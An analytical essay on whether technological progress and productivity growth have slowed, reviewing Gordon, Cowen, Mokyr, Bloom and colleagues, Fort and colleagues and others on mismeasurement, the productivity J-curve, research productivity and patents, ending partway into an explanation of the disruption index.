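The economist Robert Gordon of Northwestern University is the best-known advocate of the view that new inventions have much less effect than earlier ones did on how much people produce and how they live. He accepts that people still invent at a rapid pace. In *Declining American economic growth despite ongoing innovation* (Gordon, 2018), he notes that the number of patents issued in the United States rose by 27.9% between 2006 and 2016.

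### A century that can't be repeated

*Is U.S. Economic Growth Over?* (Gordon, 2012) divides modern growth into three industrial revolutions. The first, from 1750 to 1830, brought steam engines, cotton spinning and railways. The second, from 1870 to 1900, brought electricity, the internal combustion engine and running water with indoor plumbing. The third began with computers around 1960 and later brought the internet and mobile phones.

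Gordon considers the second industrial revolution by far the most important because it changed almost every part of daily life. In the 1880s the average housewife in North Carolina walked 148 miles a year carrying 35 tons of water. Horses dropped five to ten tons of manure per square mile of city every day. A century later, homes had running water and cars had replaced horses. Gordon (2016) notes in *Off Its Pinnacle* that life expectancy at birth rose from 45 years to 72 between 1870 and 1970.

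Many of these changes can happen only once. The United States went from 75% rural to 80% urban, and homes that used to freeze in winter and bake in summer now stay at 72°F all year. The great inventions also led to others, such as air conditioning and interstate highways, which spread the benefits over about a hundred years. By 1970, in Gordon's account, little remained except refinements, such as central air conditioning in place of window units.

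Computers then produced one shorter revival. They ended the retyping of documents and replaced library card files and paper parts catalogues, but most of these conversions were over by 2005. Gordon thinks later devices such as the smartphone mainly gave people new ways to communicate and entertain themselves. In a debate that Kiesling describes in *Economist Debate on Technological Progress*, Gordon argued that only about 7% of US consumer spending was related to audio, video or computing. Kiesling replied that regulation explains much of the apparent stagnation in electricity, medicine and finance.

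Gordon's estimates of total factor productivity (TFP), some of which Daily Quiddity (2016) quotes, follow the same pattern. US TFP grew by 1.89% a year between 1920 and 1970 and by 0.57% between 1970 and 1994. It then grew by about 1% a year until 2004 and by about 0.4% a year over the next decade.

Output per hour also rose faster in the late 1990s and early 2000s, at roughly 3% a year according to *AI Productivity Growth Won't Match the Computer Revolution* (Frey, 2026). Gordon's figures, which cover the whole economy including government, are somewhat lower: 2.3% a year in 1891–1972, 1.4% in 1972–96, 2.5% in 1996–2004 and 1.3% in 2004–12. By this measure, the second industrial revolution supported fast growth for 81 years and the third for eight.

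Gordon also calculates how much the revival added to output per hour. In 2012 an average hour of work produced $53.90 of output at 2005 prices. It would have produced $49.60 if productivity growth had stayed at its 1972–96 rate, and $83.20 if it had stayed at its 1948–72 rate. Computers and the internet therefore made up $4.30 of a $33.60 shortfall, or about 13%.

The figures are good evidence that growth slowed, but the once-only argument is weaker than it looks, because every invention happens only once. Once-only changes can explain why a burst of growth ends, but they don't show whether another will follow. In 1870, just before the most productive century in history, someone could have correctly pointed out that the telegraph had made long-distance messages almost instant and that this could never happen again.

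Gordon's best-known thought experiment has a similar weakness. He asks audiences whether they would rather give up everything invented since 2002 or give up running water and indoor toilets. Almost everyone gives up the recent inventions. But the question compares ten years of inventions with one of the most valuable inventions ever made. People would also choose running water and indoor toilets over the inventions of most decades before 1970.

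### Cowen and the headwinds

The economist Tyler Cowen made a related argument in *The Great Stagnation* (2011). He thought the United States had grown rich partly on "low-hanging fruit" and had now picked most of it. The fruit was free land, major technological breakthroughs and bright children with little schooling, so only the second kind was technological. Brynjolfsson, Benzell and Rock (2020) associate Cowen with the view that good ideas still exist but are getting harder to develop. Cowen was more hopeful than Gordon and expected the stagnation to end eventually.

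Gordon's gloomiest forecasts depend heavily on what he calls headwinds. In 2012 he listed six: an aging population, stalled progress in education, inequality, globalization, the cost of dealing with energy and environmental problems, and debt. None of these is a decline in invention. His 2016 forecast for the years 2015 to 2040 shows how much they matter:

| Step | Points per year | Growth per year after this step |
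|---|---|---|
| Output per hour, average of 1970–94 and 2004–15 | – | 1.38% |
| Slower progress in education | −0.18 | 1.20% |
| Fewer hours worked per person, mainly because of retirement | −0.40 | 0.80% |
| Rising inequality | −0.40 | 0.40% |
| Higher taxes or lower benefits | −0.10 | 0.30% |

The final figure is growth in the median person's income after tax. ITIF's *Robert Gordon’s Cassandra World* (2014) objected that an earlier version of this forecast was mostly about taxes, transfers and inequality. That criticism is fair if someone uses the 0.3% as evidence about technology. Only the first line concerns technology, and there Gordon assumed that growth would continue at the rate of the slow periods since 1970 and did not predict a further decline in innovation.

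Education affects productivity, but not enough to explain the slowdown. According to estimates Gordon cites, education contributed 0.41 percentage points a year to growth in 1960–80 and 0.26 in 1980–2005. That drop of 0.15 points is small compared with the fall in growth of output per hour, from 2.82% a year in 1920–70 to 1.75% in 1970–2006.

Weak investment is harder to rule out as a cause of slower productivity growth. US net investment fell from an average of 3.45% of the business capital stock in 1950–86 to 1.5% in 2010–15, and workers' productivity grows more slowly when they get less new equipment. Gordon replies that companies invested less partly because innovation gave them fewer profitable things to invest in. Both effects are plausible, and the figures alone can't show which is larger. Other economists blame weaker competition or falling research productivity.

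### Did other rich countries slow down?

Yearly growth in output per hour also slowed in other countries, according to Gordon's figures, so the causes were probably not purely American.

| Period | Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Hong Kong and Singapore | Western Europe | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–70 | 6.71% | 4.76% | 2.61% |
| 1970–96 | 3.47% | 2.73% | 1.50% |
| 1996–2006 | 2.47% | 1.50% | 2.38% |
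| 2006–16 | 1.45% | 0.55% | 0.93% |

Some of this slowdown was bound to happen, because after 1950 Europe and East Asia were rebuilding from war and catching up with technology that Americans already used. But catching up can't explain the whole pattern, because by 2006–16 growth in Western Europe was slower than in the United States.

The figures for 1996–2006 fit poorly with Gordon's argument. European and Asian companies could buy the same computers and software as American ones, yet only the United States had a revival in productivity growth. Gordon says the reasons "are not well understood", but the contrast shows that productivity growth can speed up or slow down for reasons other than the supply of inventions.

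### Mokyr's taller ladders

Joel Mokyr, an economic historian at Northwestern who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, has argued against Gordon for more than a decade. He accepts that investment, trade and better institutions all bring diminishing returns, but thinks technology may be different because it improves the science that later technology depends on.

Mokyr's main evidence is scientific instruments. *The Past and Future of Innovation* (Mokyr 2025), the slides for his Nobel lecture, traces the steam engine back to laboratory equipment. Evangelista Torricelli discovered atmospheric pressure in 1643, Otto von Guericke built a vacuum pump, and Denis Papin then designed an early steam engine. Joseph Jackson Lister's improved microscope of around 1830 let biologists see bacteria clearly, which led to the germ theory of disease. X-ray crystallography, developed in 1912, helped reveal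 the structure of DNA 41 years later. In an essay for VoxEU, Mokyr writes that science builds "taller and taller ladders", which let people reach fruit that used to be too high.

The laser is a more recent case. In his lecture, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Is Progress Sustainable?* (2026), Mokyr notes that physicists used lasers to detect gravitational waves, while other researchers use them to analyze proteins, deep-sea sediments and rocks on Mars. He also thinks inventors can now find existing knowledge much more easily, because searching enormous databases is fast and almost free.

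Mokyr's argument about better instruments is a good reason to doubt that invention must run out, but it doesn't show how fast technology will advance. Researchers have had lasers since 1960, and they got DNA sequencing and powerful computers during the decades when productivity growth slowed. If better instruments were enough, growth should have risen in those years. Mokyr can answer that the benefits take a long time to arrive, but then his argument depends on how long the delay is.

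Mokyr also argues that technology creates its own demand, because solutions cause new problems. For example, bacteria become resistant to antibiotics, so researchers have to find new antibiotics. But a drug that replaces one that has stopped working only restores what doctors could already do, so this kind of invention could continue at a high rate without raising productivity.

Mokyr wrote that technology could change life in the foreseeable future as much as it had in the 150 years since the American Civil War. Gordon, in reply, took the foreseeable future to be 50 years. Productivity had grown by about 2% a year since 1865, so he calculated that the same change in a third of the time would require growth of 6% a year. The calculation is right, but Gordon chose the 50-year period. Over a century, the required rate would be 3%, about the same as in the computer boom.

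### Free goods and missing output

The slowdown may be partly an illusion. Gross domestic product (GDP) counts most goods at the price people pay, so it largely misses the value of free search engines, maps and videos. GDP has never included consumer surplus, the difference between what people would be willing to pay for something and what they actually pay.

Mismeasurement can explain a slowdown only if statisticians now miss more growth than they used to. If they understate growth by one point every year, the level of output is wrong, but the error doesn't make growth appear to speed up or slow down. Free digital services also can't explain a slowdown that began in the 1970s, so the argument is mainly about the years after 2004.

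Gordon reviews several attempts to measure the error. On the official figures, growth in US output per hour fell by 1.45 percentage points between 1996–2006 and 2006–16. In 2017, Chad Syverson surveyed estimates of the value of free internet services. Most of the estimates would offset less than 0.1 points of the slowdown, but one plausible method gives 0.6 points, or about two-fifths of the slowdown.

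Other errors work in the opposite direction. David Byrne, John Fernald and Marshall Reinsdorf found in 2016 that official statistics had always understated improvements in computers and communications equipment. The United States made less of this equipment after 2004 and imported more, so the error had a smaller effect on measured growth. Correcting it makes the slowdown about 0.3 points larger. Subtracting that from Syverson's highest estimate leaves about 0.3 points, or a fifth of the slowdown, and subtracting it from most of the other estimates leaves nothing.

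American multinationals also report some of their domestic output as if it came from abroad. A 2017 study by Fatih Guvenen and colleagues estimated that this reduced measured productivity growth by 0.1 percentage points a year in 1994–2004, 0.25 in 2004–08 and zero in 2008–14. Correcting for it therefore adds some growth in the middle period but makes the slowdown since 2008 slightly larger.

Earlier inventions brought unmeasured benefits too. GDP did not record the full value of electric light, clean water, or the fall in US infant mortality from 22% in 1890 to less than 1% after 1950. Gordon thinks these benefits were far larger than those of free internet services, so counting them all would make the mid-century peak even higher. No one has added them all up, but he is probably right. Mismeasurement may explain a small part of the recent slowdown, and it makes the longer decline look milder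 than it was.

### Waiting for the benefits

Productivity could also be low because companies haven't yet learned to use recent inventions. The usual precedent is electricity. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David described how slowly American factories adopted electric motors. Many owners first used one large motor to turn the shafts and belts that a steam engine had turned, which changed little. The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor, because factories could then arrange machines in the order of the work. This required new buildings and new habits, and took about 40 years from the first power stations.

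Gordon's own history includes the same delay. The great inventions date from 1870 to 1900, but TFP grew fastest between 1920 and 1970. His critics can reasonably ask why computers should get less time to raise productivity. He answers that companies exploited computers much faster than they had exploited earlier inventions, and the office conversions of the 1990s support this claim.

Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson developed a theory of the delay, the productivity J-curve. It applies to general-purpose technologies, which spread widely, keep improving and prompt further inventions. To benefit from one, a company has to retrain people, redesign its procedures and organize its data. This work costs money and produces something valuable, but national accounts mostly don't count the result as output.

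Suppose a company with 100 workers makes 100 units a day and assigns ten of them to redesign its procedures. Production falls to 90 while hours stay the same, so measured productivity drops by 10%, even though the ten are doing useful work. When they finish, all 100 workers use the new procedures and make 115 units a day, so measured productivity jumps by 28%. That overstates the improvement, because some of the extra output comes from an investment that no one recorded. On a chart, productivity dips and then rises well above its starting point, roughly like a J.

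The theory predicts a dip while companies are investing heavily, then a period of unusually fast growth. Once companies have reorganized, productivity is higher, but its growth returns to whatever rate new inventions can support.

Computers fit the J-curve theory in one respect. In 1987 Robert Solow joked that computers were everywhere except in the productivity statistics, and productivity growth rose sharply about nine years later. But Gordon cites research showing that in the 1970s and 1980s computers were too small a share of all capital to affect national productivity much. If so, the effort of adopting them is also unlikely to have caused most of the first slowdown. Adopting AI can't explain the second slowdown either, because that began around 2004 and few companies invested heavily in AI until the 2010s. The J-curve may still be right about AI, but it is a poor explanation of the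 earlier slow growth.

### Constant amounts or constant percentages?

Both sides have so far assumed that healthy growth means a constant percentage each year. Thomas Philippon and colleagues challenge that assumption, finding that US TFP rises by roughly constant amounts instead. If TFP is 1 in 1947 and gains 0.025 every year, growth starts at 2.5%. By 1987 TFP has doubled to 2, so the same gain is only 1.25%, and by 2007 it is 1%.

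Jones and colleagues tested this by using an additive and an exponential model to forecast TFP ten years ahead from various past dates. They initially gave the additive model a 10% chance of being better. That probability stayed near 10% until about the 1970s and then climbed close to 100%, apart from a short dip in the 2000s. The additive model's average squared error was less than half the exponential model's. It also forecast better in 22 of 23 countries, and TFP in South Korea and Taiwan rose in nearly straight lines even during their economic miracles. The evidence for China was ambiguous.

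This changes what counts as a slowdown. If growth is normally a constant percentage, the fall from 2.5% to 1% means something went wrong, and exhausted inventions are a possible cause. But 1% is expected if growth normally adds a constant amount each year, and a slowdown would then mean smaller yearly gains. By that standard, the United States has not slowed since the 1930s, but *Additive Growth* finds a slowdown in the euro area since the late 1990s.

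The size of the yearly gain has also changed a few times, in the late 1600s, the early 1800s and around 1930. The last change supports Gordon, since the yearly US gain roughly tripled between the early 1930s and 1950 as industry took up the great inventions. But there was no matching drop around 1970, when he thinks their effects ran out.

Additive growth explains the long decline in Gordon's figures well, but not the sharp drop in the 1970s or the computer revival. A constant gain of 0.025 implies average TFP growth of 1.3% a year in 1970–94, 1.1% in 1994–2004 and 1.0% in 2004–14. Gordon's estimates for the same periods are 0.57%, about 1% and about 0.4%. His are lower partly because he also subtracts the effect of education, but that doesn't account for their rise and fall.

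Whether the gains are constant also depends on how economists write the formula. TFP multiplies all output, but some economists use a technology term, M, that multiplies only labor. If capital's share is one-third, M equals TFP raised to the power 1.5, so constant gains in TFP become growing gains in M. It is safer to conclude that the percentage growth rate is falling, because that is true in both versions.

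The forum post *Is growth linear, not exponential?* asks why computers haven't caused a break like the one in the 1930s, and whether the next general-purpose technology is late. Electricity caused its break about 50 years after the first power stations opened. With the same delay after the first commercial computers, another break would have come around 2010, but Jones and colleagues found none in data up to 2022. Three past breaks are too few to predict when the next one should come.

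### The bet on the 2020s

Gordon and Brynjolfsson made a bet on this dispute before generative AI. According to *The Coming Productivity Growth* (2021), Brynjolfsson predicted that output per hour in US private business outside farming would grow by an average of more than 1.8% a year from the start of 2020 to the end of 2029. Growth had averaged 1.1% in the 2010s. They bet $400, but Brynjolfsson told Marketplace for *Economists are betting on an AI productivity boom* (2025) that it was more of a "reputational bet".

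The bet sets a date by which the growth predicted by the J-curve theory should appear, which the theory itself does not do. It is a weaker test of whether technology is accelerating, because Brynjolfsson would win with growth of 1.9%, which is still below the 2.3% average of 1891–1972.

In 2018 Gordon expected AI to replace jobs in a "steady, evolutionary way". He noted that it had been in use for at least two decades, in telephone systems that recognize speech and Amazon's book recommendations, for example. AI can now do much more than those systems could. In *AI-driven Productivity Growth Is Here. And It's Just Getting Started*, Andrew McAfee, a friend and co-author of Brynjolfsson's, describes a colleague who used AI to write 10,000 lines of finished code in a day. Gordon's argument about offices is less dated, since writing code faster doesn't help the many industries that move, build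 or repair things.

McAfee also quotes Brynjolfsson's claim in early 2026 that the United States was moving from the investment phase of the J-curve to a "harvest phase". Fortune (2026) reported that Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, still saw no sign of AI in economy-wide data.

Mokyr welcomed AI in fairly measured terms. In October 2025 he compared it to the computer of the 1950s and 1960s and the personal computer of the 1980s and 1990s, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Nobel Prize in Economics co-winner Joel Mokyr sees AI innovation as progress* (2025). A Gordon supporter could accept that comparison, because on Gordon's figures computers brought only eight years of faster growth. In his Nobel lecture two months later, Mokyr treated AI mainly as a scientific instrument, calling it a "fabulous" research assistant and citing Google DeepMind's GNoME,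 which had identified 2.2 million new crystal structures. If AI helps scientists as the microscope did, its largest effects will come through discoveries that nobody has yet turned into products.

The same lecture slides refer to an acceleration of technological change in recent decades, and even to "acceleration in the rate of acceleration", but do not measure either. Mokyr considers such speed dangerous because political institutions adapt slowly. He worries about nationalism, hostility to experts and immigration rules that keep scientists out. Chicago Booth Review's *What a Nobel Laureate Fears More than AI*, published in November 2026, reports that these social and political institutions still worry him more than AI does.

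## Are ideas getting harder to find?

Productivity growth slowed while the United States put far more effort into research. According to *Draft for comment*, the number of American scientists and engineers working in research rose from fewer than 200,000 in 1950 to nearly a million in 1987, yet growth per person did not speed up to match. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) looked for the same contrast in the whole economy, in individual industries and in companies, and found it almost everywhere. They concluded that growth has continued only because research effort keeps rising.

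### Growth per researcher

The calculation starts from a simple equation:

growth rate of technology = research productivity × effective researchers

No one can observe research productivity directly, so Bloom and colleagues calculate it by dividing growth by the number of researchers. If 1,000 researchers produce growth of 2% a year, and 2,000 later produce the same 2%, research productivity has halved. Like TFP, this measure is a residual. *Draft for comment* points out that anything that goes wrong between the laboratory and the wider economy can lower it.

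For the US economy, "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" uses average TFP growth in each decade as the growth rate. It counts effective researchers by dividing national investment in "intellectual property products" by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This investment is mostly research and development (R&D) but includes software, books, music and films. The result is the number of skilled people the money could have hired. Research spending pays for equipment as well as salaries, but this method still gives a consistent measure of effort. It also gives less weight to less talented researchers, as long as they earn less.

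By this measure, research effort rose 23-fold between the 1930s and the early 2000s, while research productivity fell 41-fold. The second number sounds like a collapse in technological progress, but most of it is the first number over again:

41 ≈ 23 × 1.8

The fall in research productivity combines a 23-fold rise in effort with a 1.8-fold fall in TFP growth, which ended at about 56% of its 1930s rate. Even if growth had not slowed, research productivity would have fallen 23-fold. Between the 1980s and the 2000s it fell by a factor of 1.7, entirely because effort rose. The result therefore depends very little on the slowdown that Gordon describes.

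The answer depends on what one expected extra researchers to achieve. If research productivity had stayed at its 1930s level, growth would have become 23 times as fast. *Draft for comment* quotes a similar calculation by the blogger Scott Alexander, in which growth of 2% a year in 1930 would have reached about 50% by now.

### Chips, crops, medicine and companies

Research productivity can appear to fall across a whole economy even if it is constant for each product. This can happen if the number of products grows along with the number of researchers, so that each product has as many researchers as before. Bloom and colleagues therefore repeated the calculation for narrower cases.

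| Case | Period | Research effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors per chip | 1971–2014 | rose 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | rose 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rose 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | rose 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs approved | 1970–2014 | rose 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
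| Cancer survival, all publications | 1975–2006 | rose 3.5-fold | fell 1.2-fold |
| Cancer survival, clinical trials only | 1975–2006 | rose 14-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Sales of 469 listed companies | three decades | rose 4-fold | fell 9-fold |

Chips are the clearest case. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors on a chip doubled every two years throughout the period, so any rise in research effort lowers research productivity by the same factor. Effort is harder to measure, because chip companies also do research unrelated to packing in more transistors. Estimates of the industry-wide fall in research productivity range from 8-fold to 26-fold, depending on how much of that unrelated research is left out.

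The crop results are much more sensitive to what counts as research. Yields of corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat grew by about 1.5% a year on average. Research on better seeds grew very quickly, but research on pesticides and herbicides grew more slowly, and including it reverses the result for cotton. Farm yields also depend on weather and on which seeds farmers plant. Some research only keeps yields from falling as pests adapt, and yield growth doesn't measure that benefit.

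In medicine, Bloom and colleagues compared research effort with new drugs and with years of life saved. They did not use percentage growth because life expectancy tends to rise by a steady number of years per decade. Each published clinical trial on cancer corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one by 2006. However, research productivity in cancer had risen from 1975 until the mid-1980s, so progress in a field can get easier before it gets harder. They also measured effort by counting publications, which can increase because scientists publish more papers about the same amount of work.

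The company data cover more of the economy but measure ideas less directly. Bloom and colleagues compared each company's R&D spending with the growth of its sales, stock market value or workforce. Companies followed for 30 years get older and larger, and their percentage growth usually slows regardless of what their researchers do. The sales comparison also left out companies that shrank on average in any decade. Dropping that rule reduced the fall in research productivity from 9-fold to between 6-fold and 8-fold, so the exclusion doesn't explain most of the fall.

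I'd put it differently for each case, but the overall pattern is hard to dismiss.

### Harder than what?

"Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" defines an idea as whatever raises productivity by a fixed percentage. The title suggests that researchers have fewer ideas than they used to, but Bloom and colleagues acknowledge that a more accurate title might be "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?"

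*Draft for comment* illustrates the difference with a company that doubles its sales every year. In one year, five salespeople each sell $1 million, and in the next, ten do. If productivity means the growth rate divided by the size of the team, it has halved, although each salesperson sells as much as before. Equitable Growth's *Should-Read* makes a similar objection, asking why constant percentage growth should be the benchmark.

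For chips, the conclusion reverses if progress is measured by the number of transistors added each year instead of by percentage growth. Doubling every two years from 1971 to 2014 multiplies the number of transistors on a chip by about three million, and the yearly gain grew by the same factor. Research effort grew 18-fold, so each researcher in 2014 added more than 150,000 times as many transistors per chip as one in 1971.

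For the whole economy, research productivity has fallen steeply even when measured by absolute gains in TFP instead of growth rates. Growing about 1.5% a year, TFP nearly tripled between the 1930s and the 2000s. Growth then was 56% of the earlier rate but from a level almost three times as high, so the yearly gain was about 1.6 times as large. Research effort rose 23-fold, so the absolute gain per researcher fell about 14-fold, compared with 41-fold when measured by growth rates.

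### Why growth can continue anyway

Charles Jones, one of Bloom's co-authors, proposed an equation in 1995 in which research can get harder as technology advances. It has the same form as the equation that linked population to technology, with researchers in place of people:

growth rate of A = α·S^λ·A^(−β)

Here A is the level of technology, S is the number of effective researchers and α is a constant. The exponent λ describes how much growth rises with the number of researchers. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers produce twice the growth. If it is lower, they produce less than twice the growth because they partly duplicate each other's work. The exponent β describes how quickly research gets harder as technology improves. If β is 0, as the economist Paul Romer assumed in an influential 1990 model, a fixed number of researchers can keep growth constant forever, but if β is above 0, growth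 slows unless the number of researchers rises.

If the number of researchers grows at rate n, technology settles at a steady growth rate for the same reason as in the population version:

steady growth rate of A = λn/β

Bloom and colleagues set λ at 1 and estimate β at 3.4 for the US economy. With effort growing by 4.3% a year, the formula gives growth of about 1.3% a year. This doesn't test the equation, because the estimate of β comes from the same data. When ideas get harder to find, growth settles at a lower rate, but it doesn't fall year after year. *Draft for comment* adds that if difficulty were all that mattered, progress would have been fastest in prehistory, when people had found almost no ideas.

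The equation also explains why research productivity fell faster for chips than for the economy as a whole, even though β is only 0.2 for chips and 3.4 for the whole economy. Demand for better chips was so strong that companies kept adding researchers, and the technology advanced so far that even a small β reduced research productivity a lot.

The picture changes if effort stops rising. With S constant, the equation implies that

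growth rate after t years = g₀/(1 + β·g₀·t)

where g₀ is the growth rate at the start. If growth begins at 1% a year and β is 3.4, it falls to 0.5% after 29 years and to 0.23% after a century. Technology still improves, but over the century it gains about 55%, compared with 170% at a steady 1%. A single permanent doubling of research effort would speed up growth for a while and eventually leave technology about 23% more advanced than it would otherwise have been.

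*From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) reaches the same long-run conclusion in a model that includes Jones's equation as a special case. Spending more on research raises the level of output, but lasting growth depends on population growth. The paper also finds that growth can become unstable if existing knowledge makes discovery hard enough. New ideas then fail to replace knowledge that goes out of date, so the stock of knowledge shrinks, discovery gets easier, and the cycle starts again. For the most complicated cycles, the researchers chose parameter values to test the theory rather than estimating them from a real economy.

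Bloom and colleagues estimate that the United States must double its research effort every 13 years to keep growth constant. If a country started with 1% of its workers in research and doubled that share every 13 years, every worker would be a researcher in less than 90 years. Population growth, better-equipped laboratories or AI that does research could delay that point. Without them, growth would have to slow well before then, because other work, such as farming and health care, also needs people.

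### The burden of knowledge

In 2009 Benjamin Jones, a different economist, argued that research might get harder because inventors must learn more and more before they can add anything new. They can study for longer, or they can specialize more narrowly and work with people who know the rest. He found signs of both. Bloom and colleagues report his findings that inventors were getting their first patents at later ages and that research teams were growing. Journal authors have also become older on average, and fewer researchers contribute to several fields.

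But new knowledge sometimes replaces old knowledge instead of adding to it. Johannes Kepler's elliptical orbits replaced the elaborate systems of circles that earlier astronomers had spent years mastering, so astronomy students no longer need to learn those systems. Specialization also speeds up research by letting people rely on knowledge they don't have themselves. A biologist can use an electron microscope without being able to build one, and a programmer can write software without understanding how a factory makes chips.

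The evidence has other possible explanations too. If funding committees prefer established scientists and large, safe projects, researchers will be older and teams larger even if the subject is no harder to learn. This is plausible for universities, but most inventors with patents work for companies, where academic grants matter much less. The larger gap is that Jones did not connect inventors' ages and team sizes to total output in the data, as Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) point out in *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*. The burden of knowledge is probably real, but no one has shown how much of the fall in research productivity it explains.

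### Crowding and hiring

Research productivity could also fall because there are more researchers, even if ideas are no harder to find. Nunn, Horner and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing innovation and assimilation in research communities*, built a simple model of this. Each researcher has a level of knowledge and acts at random moments. Those at the frontier move one step ahead, while everyone else uses their turn to catch up. When someone takes a step, that person is alone at the frontier until others catch up. In a community of N researchers, the average wait for the next step is about √(π/2N), so knowledge advances at a speed of about

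√(2N/π)

A hundred times as many researchers therefore produce only ten times the progress. In a community of 10,000, fewer than 1% of actions advance the frontier, and the rest go into learning what others have found. Nunn and colleagues also cite Chu and Evans, who found that progress per person is slower in larger fields, even when the fields are equally mature.

The square root corresponds to λ = 0.5 in Jones's equation. If each step raised productivity by the same percentage, a 23-fold rise in effort would make growth 4.8 times as fast. Growth instead fell to 0.56 of its earlier rate, so the 8.5-fold shortfall must be due to harder ideas or something else. The model probably overstates crowding because it puts everyone in a single field, while researchers in a real economy can start new ones. Bloom and colleagues tried a milder λ of 0.75, which lowered the estimated decline in US research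 productivity from 5.3% to 4.1% a year.

Part of the decline in research productivity may come from hiring more researchers. Fort and colleagues describe a 2024 paper in which Ekerdt and Wu show that average research productivity falls when more people choose research over production. The people best suited to research presumably enter it first, so those who join later are less suited to it. This effect is temporary and ends when the share of workers in research stops growing. Bloom and colleagues think their wage adjustment already accounts for it, because less talented researchers earn less. But the adjustment uses the average pay of all male graduates, so its accuracy depends on how closely pay matches research talent.

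### Patents per research dollar

Bloom and colleagues' measure combines two steps. Researchers come up with ideas, and companies turn them into output. Fort and colleagues studied the steps separately. They matched US patents to Census Bureau records of private employers from 1977 to 2021, which gave them data on small and unlisted companies that most earlier research had left out.

They found little sign of a decline in the first step. Patents per inflation-adjusted dollar of R&D rose to about 1.5 times their initial level. A company that raised its R&D by 10% typically obtained about 2.5% more patents in the late 1970s and about 4.7% more by the 2010s. However, patents per R&D dollar fell among companies listed on the stock market, so studies limited to those companies would miss the wider rise.

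Simple patent counts can rise because companies patent more trivial inventions, so Fort and colleagues also counted breakthroughs, using a method that Kelly and colleagues published in 2021. A computer compares the wording of each patent with that of patents from the five years before and after it. A patent scores highly if it differs from earlier ones and resembles later ones, which suggests that other inventors followed it. Breakthroughs are the patents with the top 5% of scores since 1836. They include the telephone, the typewriter, the elevator and frozen food, according to the magazine Asterisk. Breakthroughs per R&D dollar surged around the time of the personal computer and the early internet, then dropped sharply, but ended above their starting level.

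Kelly and colleagues adjust their scores for differences between years, which removes any general rise or fall in the novelty of patents. Their count of breakthroughs can therefore show how many patents stand out from others of their time, but not whether the typical patent has become less original.

Fort and colleagues also tested whether companies patent less than before for a given amount of research. Only two of the 18 versions of this test showed a clear long-term decline, but one of those two used ordinary patents and R&D spending, the most direct measures of ideas and effort. Their evidence against the claim that ideas are getting harder to find is good, but less uniform than that count suggests.

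The two papers also contradict each other less than their titles do. Fort and colleagues count new ideas per dollar, whereas Bloom and colleagues measure percentage growth per researcher. In Jones's equation with λ = 1, new ideas per researcher are α·A^(1−β). If β is between 0 and 1, this rises as technology advances, even though percentage growth from a fixed number of researchers keeps slowing. So more patents per dollar would be evidence against the β of 3.4 for the US economy, but not against a β of 0.5. Fort and colleagues reply that the total stock of patents has grown at a rising percentage rate. Research productivity as Bloom and colleagues measure it would stay constant only if that rate rose as fast as research effort.

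Patents are also an imperfect count of ideas. Companies keep some inventions secret, and they may now patent a larger share of the rest. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that if ideas without patents matter more for growth, they could be getting harder to find while patents become more common. They argue that if patents had become less valuable, the link between a company's patents and its growth should have weakened, but it grew stronger. Growth of 10 percentage points more in a company's stock of patents went with 1.2 points more growth in sales per worker in 1977–82, and 3.7 points more in 2012–17. This doesn't prove that the patents caused the growth, because a company with a successful product may both patent more and sell more.

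### Do markets reward better companies less?

The decline appears in the part of growth that companies' own patents don't explain. After allowing for patents, size and age, Fort and colleagues found that growth in sales per worker rose until the early 1990s and then fell steadily. Between 2007 and 2017, patenting companies' total sales did not grow, because other factors offset the gain of about four percentage points predicted from their new patents.

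Companies may now benefit less from each other's ideas, perhaps because large companies have become better at keeping rivals from using theirs. Fort and colleagues' data can't show whether this is the reason. The figures would look the same if recent inventions were less useful to other companies, which would be a problem with the ideas themselves.

Asterisk attributes slower productivity growth to markets. Productivity across an economy depends on how productive companies are and on how much of the work the most productive ones do. Suppose one company makes 100 units per worker per hour, another makes 50, and each has half the workers. Average output is 75. If the more productive company comes to employ 70% of the workers, the average rises to 85 without any new invention. If more productive companies stop increasing their share of workers, the economy loses this source of growth.

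The essay cites research by Ryan Decker and colleagues, who found that the average US company's productivity kept growing at its earlier rate while less productive companies gained market share. Ufuk Akcigit and Sina Ates attribute most of the wider loss of competition to lagging companies catching up with industry leaders more slowly than before. No one has established why, but market power, regulation and poor access to finance are possible causes.

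Asterisk also cites an earlier version of Fort and colleagues' paper, which found that the average patent's stock market value has fallen. The essay presents this as a sign that markets reward good technology less. But investors may instead have judged that the newer inventions were worth less, so the finding fits either explanation.

Weaker competition is a plausible cause of slow growth in recent decades, but it can't easily explain the 23-fold rise in research effort since the 1930s. If research productivity had stayed constant, that rise would have produced growth of tens of percent a year, and weaker competition would have had to cancel it out. Competition between companies also has little to do with why it now takes 18 times as many researchers to keep doubling the number of transistors on a chip.

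## Is science producing fewer breaks with the past?

Growth per researcher depends on companies as well as laboratories, so it can fall even if researchers make as many breakthroughs as ever. Another approach is to use citations in papers and patents to estimate how often new work replaces the work it built on.

### The disruption index

If a discovery makes its own sources obsolete, later researchers should cite it without citing them. The disruption index, or CD index, is based on this idea. To score a paper, one takes the later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite either it or its sources. F is the number that cite only the paper, B the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its sources, and R the number that cite only the sources. The index is

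(F − B)/(F + B + R)

Suppose there are ten such later papers. Six cite only the paper, two cite it along with its sources, and two cite only the sources. The score is (6 − 2)/10 = 0.4. Scores range from −1, for a paper that later researchers always cite together with its sources, to 1, for a paper that completely displaces its sources.

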